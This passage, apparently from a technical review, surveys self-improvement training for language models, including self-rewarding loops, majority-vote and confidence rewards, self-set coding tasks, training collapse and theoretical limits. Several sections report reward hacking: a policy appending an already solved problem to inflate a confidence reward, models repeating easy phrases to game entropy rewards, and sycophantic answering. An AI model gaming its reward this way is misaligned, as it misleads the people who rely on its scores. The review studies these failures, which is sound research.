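|---|---|---|
| Prompts | ChatGPT | People for the examples, Llama 2-Chat for the rest |
| Example answers | ChatGPT, as the target in every round | 3,200 from people, in the initial fine-tuning |
| Ratings | None | Human rankings, used to select 1,630 judgments |
| Choice of when to stop | Two passes in each round | Claude 2 |
| Evaluation | Answer keys, GPT-4 | GPT-4, answer keys, the authors |

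The prompts were probably the least important of the three. Llama 2-Chat had learned from human preference labels, but a prompt gives the model in training no information about what a good answer looks like. Yuan and colleagues also had each of their own models write prompts in 30 trials. All the models produced usable new prompts, though the later models tended to answer them too.

Claude 2's role is harder to dismiss, because it is feedback from a stronger model. Its choice among ten saved versions conveyed about as much information as three yes-or-no answers, far less than the thousands of preference pairs. But that choice can protect a run from its most likely failure, in which the model keeps giving itself higher grades after its answers have started to get worse. The method therefore produced its own training signal but relied on Claude 2 to decide when to stop. GPT-4's evaluation wasn't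 used for training, but it does affect how far the reported gains can be trusted.

### Longer answers and unreliable grades

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding loop on two versions of Mistral 7B. They reported AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. On the stronger version, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after the first round, then fell to 24.0%, while the answers grew by 85%. Nearly all the apparent improvement was due to length. On the weaker version, the length-controlled rate began and ended at 10.7%.

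Yuan and colleagues used a model ten times as large, which may have been a better judge, so this does not prove that their gains were equally illusory. They did not report a length-controlled win rate.

Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to the model's grades. A model trained with DPO also has an implicit reward, which can be calculated from its probabilities. They compared this reward with the model's written grades, and the two disagreed about which answer in a pair was better about half the time, as often as expected by chance. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the weaker model's written grades were right in only about 50% of the pairs where it scored the two answers differently.

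Their remedy adds a term to the loss that pulls the two judges' probabilities together, and trains only on pairs where the judges agree. It also penalizes length and averages the judgments over two prompts and both orders of the answers. Over three rounds, the weaker model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, and the stronger one's from 22.1% to 35.0%. The weaker model's final rate also exceeded the 15.9% reached by a model trained with a well-regarded external reward model. On RewardBench, the judges were right more often when they agreed, though two judges inside one model can still share a mistake.

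This loop also relied on outside data. Part of the initial fine-tuning data and all the prompts came from Stanford's Alpaca collection, which Ding and colleagues note was distilled from an older OpenAI model.

### Judges that stop improving

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model gets no training in grading after the initial fine-tuning, so its grading improves only as a side effect of learning to give better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, identifies this as the reason such loops stop improving, and adds a step in which the model judges its own judgments.

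The model grades each answer eleven times. For each prompt, the program picks the answer whose scores vary most, because the model is least certain when judging it. The program then shows the model two of the judgments at a time and prompts it to pick the one that follows the grading rules more accurately. It uses these comparisons to compute a rating for each judgment, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments become a preference pair. DPO on these pairs trains the model to judge, while DPO on pairs of answers trains it to respond, as before. To limit length, the program uses the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the chosen answer and the longest with nearly the lowest score as the rejected one.

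The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9%, and fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' example judgments raised it to 25.5%. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with the length rule brought it to 35.5%, and the version in which the model also judged its own judgments reached 39.4%. Judging the judgments therefore accounts for about four of the fourteen points gained after fine-tuning. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds, so the experiment does not show that judging can keep improving indefinitely.

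The experiment used no new human labels, and its final model did slightly better than a model trained with a similar method that used an external reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. But Meta had already fully instruction-trained the starting model, and the experiment reused Yuan and colleagues' example judgments and the prompts from Llama 2-Chat.

More recent work keeps training the judge throughout. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a judge of answers about images over four rounds, without human labels or a stronger teacher. The share of its generated training data that passed the method's own filter rose from 19% to 43%, mostly in the early rounds. In *J-Zero* (2026), a loop that starts without any example data, the judge adapts alongside the model that solves the tasks, mainly to stay suited to the latest model's answers. The judge's general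 accuracy also rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, mainly on the hardest pairs.

### Pairs that become too similar

Wang and colleagues found another reason progress stops. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and the two become hard to tell apart. In a self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini scored the chosen and rejected answers from each round, and the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine.

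When two answers are nearly identical, they give DPO little training signal, because raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other almost cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that this part of the update is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations.

Wang and colleagues solve this by taking the chosen and rejected answers from different points in training. The rejected answer comes from the original fine-tuned model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. To get better chosen answers, they first use DPO on these pairs to train a temporary copy of the current model, which then writes new answers. If its best answer outscores the current model's best, that answer becomes the chosen one. They then train the current model with DPO on the improved pairs. Because each round involves training twice,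 they compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with their method, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

The seed data here relied less on human judgment than Wang and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o evaluated the answers behind the example judgments, and they kept 1,871 examples in which its ranking matched what they call the original human ratings. Those ratings came from UltraFeedback, and Tunstall and colleagues report that GPT-4 supplied them. Wang and colleagues were therefore checking one OpenAI model against another, where Yuan and colleagues had used human rankings.

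### Mathematics, one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to fix the failure in mathematics. They argue that a single score for a long solution is too coarse and too unreliable. In their check, GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human judgment 32% of the time, while its comparisons between two individual steps agreed 88% of the time.

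The model solves a problem step by step. At each point it writes six possible next steps, compares them in pairs, and continues from the one that wins most often. The best and worst steps form a preference pair for DPO. If all six do equally well, the program goes back a step and tries again.

| Average over six mathematics tests | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 36.1 | 48.6 |
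| After fine-tuning on examples | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| After three rounds of judging steps | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, after fine-tuning on its own examples | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, after three rounds | 53.1 | 55.8 |

The loop raised the scores, while ordinary self-rewarding helped the smaller model a little and hurt the larger one. But two of the tests have very few questions, and about three fifths of the smaller model's gain comes from four more correct answers on one and two more on the other.

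For both models, fine-tuning on the examples contributed more than self-training did, and those examples depended heavily on OpenAI's o1 and on human labels. o1 divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. For the examples of judging, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels for individual steps, used it to find good and bad steps, and had o1 write the judgments. After this fine-tuning, the smaller model judged 92.8% of test pairs correctly and the larger model 95.6%. After three rounds of self-training, the figures were 92.2% and 95.6%. In mathematics, self-training improved the model's solutions by using the judging it had learned from o1 and from people, but it did not improve the judging itself.

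### Honesty and safety

Few of these experiments used any measure other than AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Both benchmarks measure whether a judge likes a model's answers, so a model can score well while inventing facts or helping with something dangerous.

Chen and colleagues reported TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because it belongs to the leaderboard. The score rose by 11 points, all in the first two rounds. This is a real gain in truthfulness but a narrow one, because the leaderboard's version measures how much probability the model gives to true answers rather than false ones, and the model writes no answers itself. The paper's sample outputs suggest that the model learned the wording of honest answers more readily than honesty itself. One prompt asked how the economy of Horsham compared with those of nearby towns. The dataset's answer disclaimed having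 current data and gave no figures. After three rounds of SPIN, the model's answer also disclaimed having recent data, but then quoted growth forecasts for the town and its region from a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC.

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA. Theirs scored 54.4%, which was 2.7 points above the best result from ordinary self-rewarding.

There is less evidence about safety. Tunstall and colleagues, whose work supplied SPIN's starting model, say they did not consider whether their models produce harmful answers. Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work and suggest that a model could grade its own answers for safety, but their grading prompt does not ask it to. The prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, the manner of an AI assistant, and expert quality, and none explicitly for being true or harmless. *Meta-Rewarding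 Language Models* uses the same five points. Zhou and colleagues' RewardBench results and those in *J-Zero* include safety questions, but they test whether the judge recognizes the safer of two answers, which is weak evidence of how the model itself responds to a dangerous request. *J-Zero*'s judge was already right on 98.7% of the safety pairs before the loop began.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of dishonest behavior. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user's stated view. Its training loop is of a different kind, adapted from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research in which respondents give an answer and also predict what others will say. The rule gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The paper applies this rule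 to a group of answers sampled from the model, so the reward requires no answer key. The training reduced sycophancy as much as training on the correct answers did, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the score for predictions.

Two of the runs lowered their sycophancy score by answering identically whether or not the user had expressed a view, a problem that was visible only in their accuracy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* also compares several scoring rules and finds that only those that give rarer answers a higher reward reduce sycophancy. Majority voting, a common reward for training models without an answer key, rewards the most common answer instead, and the paper does not test its effect on sycophancy.

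## Self-improvement experiments without human answers or ratings

Most self-rewarding loops start from examples of good answers or good grading. Other methods use no human answers or preference labels during their rounds of improvement. Their rewards come from agreement among the model's own answers, the model's confidence, or running code on tasks the model set itself.

Many of these methods train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ and converts it into an advantage,

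$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

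### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise.

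The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, separately on each of four tests. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 hard questions, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model was scored on the same questions it had just been trained on, so these results aren't comparable with ordinary test scores. But the training data contained no answers to memorize, and training on one test also raised the model's scores on others. On MATH-500, TTRL did almost as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers.

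Training raised scores above those of the starting model's majority answers, because the program counts the votes again as training proceeds and the labels improve with the model. On a set of AMC competition problems, a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above the score its majority answers had earned at the start.

TTRL also works when the vote is usually wrong, which is harder to explain. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched the ones an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 7, and of ten solutions, three end in 5, one ends in 7 and six end in other numbers. The vote picks 5, so the three solutions ending in 5 wrongly earn 1 and the one ending in 7 wrongly earns 0. The other six are also wrong, so they correctly earn 0.

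The 92% is only about five points above what a program would score by giving every answer a reward of 0. The model initially solved about 13% of the problems, so that program would have matched the rewards from the answer key about 87% of the time. The few wrong rewards also do the most harm. In the example, only the 5s have a positive advantage, so training makes that wrong answer more common.

Part of the gain probably came from the model learning to write shorter solutions that ended in a clear answer, often to problems it could apparently already solve. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were correct. On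 the hardest problems the gain was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when a model has too little knowledge of the task.

Later work addresses majority votes that select a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in every round, and uses an outside tool to correct it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer to a complex problem is often not the most frequent one, and that voting discards all other information in the sampled answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when the agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that rule out unlikely answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement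 Learning* (November 2026) noted that there was still no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this with a method called Intuitor, which rewards the model's confidence in each token it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is

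$$u(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\;\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, the set of all tokens the model can write. The measure is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a certainty of 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

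The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection with three different rewards:

| Reward used on the MATH problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
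| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, training with the correct answers did almost no better than training with the majority vote, and the confidence reward came within a few points of both. The confidence reward did better than the other two on code, although the training data contained no code. The team found that models trained with the confidence reward wrote longer solutions and often reasoned in words before answering, which may explain the difference.

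The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the test's chat format. Training taught it to respond properly, so the gain does not show that it learned school mathematics from its own confidence.

The confidence score has to come from the current model. When the researchers took it from a fixed copy of the starting model, the policy learned to exploit it after about 100 updates by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Runs that used scores from the current model remained stable.

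### Tasks that the model sets itself

TTRL and Intuitor both need a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own. The model proposes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The interpreter checks its answer.

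Before accepting a task, the system confirms that the program runs without error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{s}$, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s}=0 \text{ or } \bar{s}=1,\\ 1-\bar{s} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

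The reward is therefore 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time. It is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although the researchers describe the formula as favoring moderate difficulty.

The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on three coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and its average on six mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, though the model never practised a mathematics problem. The mean of the two averages, 50.4, was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. In mathematics alone, several models trained on such problems scored higher, the best at 45.8. The overall gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-collected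 problems. The Llama model also occasionally wrote chains of thought that Zhao, Wu and colleagues call concerning and cite as a reason for work on safety-aware training.

| External input | TTRL | Intuitor | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The test's own questions | 7,500 MATH problems | One trivial program as an optional seed |
| Source of the reward | Agreement among answers | Certainty about each token | Results of running code |
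| Other human design | Program that extracts and compares answers | Prompt format | Three task types, prompts, safety filter |

All three also start from a model pretrained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) does not. One model writes programs, a computer runs them, and a second model, starting from random parameters, learns to predict their output. The second model's predictions of natural data improved steadily with more computing. It is still far from a useful assistant, but the experiment shows that some of what pretraining teaches does not have to come from human text.

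### How intrinsic rewards fail

The early papers mostly report gains from fairly short runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most thorough test of what happens if training continues. The team, several of whom had worked on TTRL, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority voting and once with the correct answers, and tested it on three competition sets.

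At first, rewarding the model by voting worked at least as well as rewarding it with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, because the model increasingly gave the same wrong answer to a question. The team repeated the experiment with five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Every method and nearly every setting first raised performance and then lowered it, and they differed mainly in when the decline began. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

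The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and Intuitor's self-certainty lasted longest and declined gradually. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of each token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, made answers too long. They average over tokens, so the model could raise its score by repeating phrases that were easy to predict.

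To see what the rewards did, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether it was right or wrong. Training corrected a wrong answer in two cases and made a right answer wrong in the remaining case.

When trained on 32 or 128 problems, the model did not collapse within 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Training on 40 test problems was also stable. This helps explain TTRL's success on AIME 2024, which has few questions. The team suggests that a model can settle on answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the divergence with 512 problems.

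A further test used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and on AMC problems. It cannot have learned which answers were right from labels that were nearly all wrong. The gains may have come from better formatting, since the paper cites earlier work that attributes early gains from intrinsic rewards to learning the correct output format. The result also shows that a useless reward can look like a good one in a short experiment.

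### Model Collapse Step

The time before collapse depends heavily on the model. In runs with majority voting, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a related Qwen model with further reasoning training, more than 80% of rewards were correct throughout the run. He and colleagues used the time before collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

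Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards an answer key would give. By then, nearly all the model's answers match a majority vote that is nearly always wrong. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with correct answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted those gains better than the usual static test, which measures how often at least one of many attempts is right. Finding it for all seven models took about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

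Seven models from three families are a small sample, and differences between the families could account for much of the correlation. The measure also requires correct answers, despite the claim that it doesn't, because the paper defines the collapse step by comparing rewards with an answer key. Without the key, a developer would see that the model's answers had converged, but not whether they had converged on the right ones.

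### Checks that bring in facts from outside

He et al. expect intrinsic rewards to have limited use in the future, in test-time training on small datasets and in choosing which model to train. They expect further growth to come from rewards based on information from outside the model. A majority vote can reward the same false answer in every round, whereas checking predictions with a Python interpreter gives no reward for a false one, however often the model repeats it. The interpreter's checks also don't become less accurate as the model improves.

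Automatic checks are useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. Finding the integral of a function can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed solution by evaluating it at a few points. A proof may take years to discover, yet the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds. Ordinary text can also supply rewards, for instance when a model reasons about a passage and then predicts how it continues. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish data that a model obtains by acting in an environment from data that it generates entirely from its own parameters.

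The team's own experiment is less clear-cut. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. The model wrote solutions and then judged them itself, following a verification prompt. Using these judgments as the reward worked much better than using an entropy reward. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then recovered, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-trained model went from just above 60% to over 80%.

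The paper presents this as external reward, but the model itself was the judge, without feedback from a program on whether the arithmetic was right. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a model can improve by using its own judgments when judging is much easier than doing the task. The method also depended on the prompt's wording, since the base model succeeded with only one of the two verification prompts.

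### Collapse with a correct reward

Training can also collapse when the reward comes from an outside check, such as running the model's programs. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (June 2026), Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using REINFORCE, a simple predecessor of GRPO. The reward was 1 for a program that worked and 0 for one that did not. In one 200-step run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero.

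The reward in this experiment measured success directly, so reward and accuracy fell together, whereas with intrinsic rewards the reward rises while accuracy falls. The model was therefore not exploiting a faulty reward. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the policy to a few brittle patterns and overwrote its broader ability to write code. The 200-step curve comes from a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds also peaked and then declined, though less steeply.

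A KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far training moves a model, did not help. Over three successive runs of 50 steps, the model ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with the penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without it. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each run close to the damaged model from the previous run.

Lin then compared three other remedies in chains of ten 20-step runs. CARE records how earlier runs went and uses that record to choose a checkpoint and decide whether to shorten or repeat a run. Early stopping carries the best checkpoint forward and ends the next run soon after the point where the previous one peaked. The third remedy replaces REINFORCE with GRPO.

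| Average success rate after ten runs | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

Early stopping and GRPO clearly helped the larger model, but GRPO did not prevent the collapse. Within each run, the success rate still fell about 17 points from its peak, much as it had under REINFORCE. When Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, two of the three chains ended at 28% and 23%, and the third fell to zero in its last run.

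The untrained 7B model scored 25%, so no remedy in the table finished above the starting point on average. The figures are also noisy, since each comes from only three to five chains. In a separate comparison after five runs, CARE scored 20.0% and ordinary training 12.3%, but when Lin retested the final checkpoints, CARE scored 26.8% and ordinary training 41.5%. The experiment is much better evidence of collapse than of any ranking of the remedies.

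### Stopping before the decline

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (September 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues compared six methods over 15 rounds and found the same rise and decline. One of the methods, Absolute Zero, checks answers by running code, but this did not prevent the decline either.

In R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question match its most common answer, and the solver gets a reward for giving that most common answer. The solver's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose to 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had lost some solutions entirely as well as becoming less consistent.

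The researchers argue that the loop runs out of new material, and they measure this with a small language model. After each round, they train the small model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the text of the next round. If $\bar\ell$ is its average loss per token, the information gain of round $t$ is

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the text from round $t$ and the small model has learned from $D_{t-1}$. A loss of 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new gives a gain of 0.3. If the two losses are equal, the new round contains little that the last one did not. Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

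In all six methods, the gain fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Applying the stopping rule raised their average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below what choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight would have achieved. The rule requires no answer key, and in one setup it added about 2% to the total computation.

Their full method also gives more weight to questions and answers that differ from the previous round's. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over seven mathematics tests was 50.2 without either remedy, 52.5 with stopping alone, which preserved the loop's earlier gains, and 53.6 with both. When the researchers then added outside problems similar to those the model had failed, the average rose further, to 55.7.

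### Beyond mathematics and code

Self-improvement has succeeded mostly in mathematics and code because those subjects suit every kind of reward described here. A program can compare two final numbers, so voting is easy. An interpreter can check any number of proposed answers cheaply, and a model can invent new coding tasks whose answers come from running the program. None of this works for essays, since no two are identical and no program can determine which is better. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed self-play studies by subject and found them concentrated where answers are verifiable. It attributes the imbalance to a "verifier's law", the idea that progress depends largely on how easily a task can be checked.

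One way forward is to make more kinds of work checkable. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a model sets itself long tasks in simulated software environments, including one where it must use several applications together. A program rewards the model by comparing the environment's final state with a reference state. No person writes the training tasks or rates the attempts, but the method still needs an environment that software can reset and inspect, and data vendors now sell such environments.

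Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without a check altogether. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, and a generator model answers the question without the hint. The program then measures how much less likely that answer would have been with the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\log \pi_G(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_G(y_t\mid q,h,y_{<t})\big].$$

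Here $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint, $y$ the unaided answer and $\pi_G$ the generator. If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is 0.69. The proposer's reward is $\delta$ minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The generator then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one. The team uses only the half of the pairs with the lower $\delta$, because answers that differ too much from what the generator normally writes can make training unstable.

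The method improved scores by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. Its weak point is the assumption that an answer written with a hint is better. A misleading hint can also change the model's answer a great deal, and the reward does not distinguish it from a helpful one. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version, but it requires that few of the hinted answers be worse. They report gains over several rounds, too few to rule out a later decline.

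*SCOPE* (2026) keeps a judge but has the model write the rubric for grading open-ended answers. The method uses no human-collected prompts and no stronger judge. Although the training used only open-ended tasks, the models also did better on short factual questions than models trained on collected data. This held in all three model families tested, with gains of up to 13.8 points. The main limit was the quality of the rubrics, since the models could apply a good rubric more reliably than write one.

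## What theory says a model can learn from itself

PaLM 2 XS improved by training on its own ratings, and several Qwen models improved by training on their own majority votes, although nobody gave them any new answers. Information theory makes this look impossible. Let $X$ stand for the ability a model is supposed to gain, and $P_t$ for its parameters after round $t$. Wang and colleagues, who proposed stopping a loop when its information gain runs out, prove that if a round draws on nothing about $X$ beyond what $P_t$ already contains, then

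$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Copying or editing a document, for example, cannot add information about the events it describes. An answer key, a Python interpreter or a new human label would break the assumption, and so would a grading prompt in which a person explains what a good answer looks like.

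The inequality still leaves room for improvement, because a model can contain information that it fails to use. The printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle and the rules of the game fix the solution, yet a person who has read both may need an hour to find it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes training loops in a similar way, as using computation to bring out "hidden knowledge" that the model cannot easily reach when it writes. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, for instance, but finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

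### When judging beats writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgment can add to its writing. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes, for instance the share that are correct. A model $g$, which may be the same one, scores those answers, and the program gives each a weight that depends on its score. Write $f_{w(g)}$ for the reweighted mix of answers. The generation-verification gap is

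$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f_{w(g)}\big) - J(f).$$

In the simplest case, the program keeps only the answers that pass. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when judging its own answers, passes 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass, so 64% of the kept answers are right, and the gap between this and the original 40% is 24 points. Training on the kept answers can teach the model to reach 64% on its first attempt. If the judge passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict the judge was. Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement, in this case 24 points out of 60, or 40%.

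The model's answers to a question must also vary, because otherwise the judge has nothing to choose between. Training must then reproduce the filtered mix of answers. If it falls short of that mix by $\varepsilon$, the model still gains at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues tested pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models of up to 72 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all judging methods, although they solved some of the problems. With certain methods, such as asking for a justification and a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. On the trivia questions in Natural Questions, the gap stayed below one point, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact, such as who won an election, cannot tell which of its guesses is right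 by rereading them. This is consistent with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model's score on the same test fell while it trained on its own grades.

The Sudoku results were less expected. A finished four-by-four grid is easy to check, but Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained practically nothing from checking their own. A task that is easy to check in principle may therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 72-billion-parameter model did benefit. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles without checking, and 25.8% of the answers it kept after checking were right.

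When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of different sizes. After one round, two models did better than their own filtered answers because they had learned to put the answer in the required format, so some of the improvement did not come from judging. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models how such a gap changes during training, but it represents both solving and verifying by the model's uncertainty, which does not depend on whether the answers are right. A gap defined this way could also close because the model had become less uncertain about wrong answers.

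### Three answers at 40%, 35% and 25%

Huang and colleagues call the training step sharpening. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ puts nearly all of its probability on the answer with the highest reward, where the reward comes from the starting model $\pi_0$ itself:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\pi_0).$$

Their theorems use the simplest such reward, $\log \pi_0(y\mid x)$. With the usual KL penalty, the exact solution is then

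$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Take a question with three possible answers, which the model gives 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a sharper model:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
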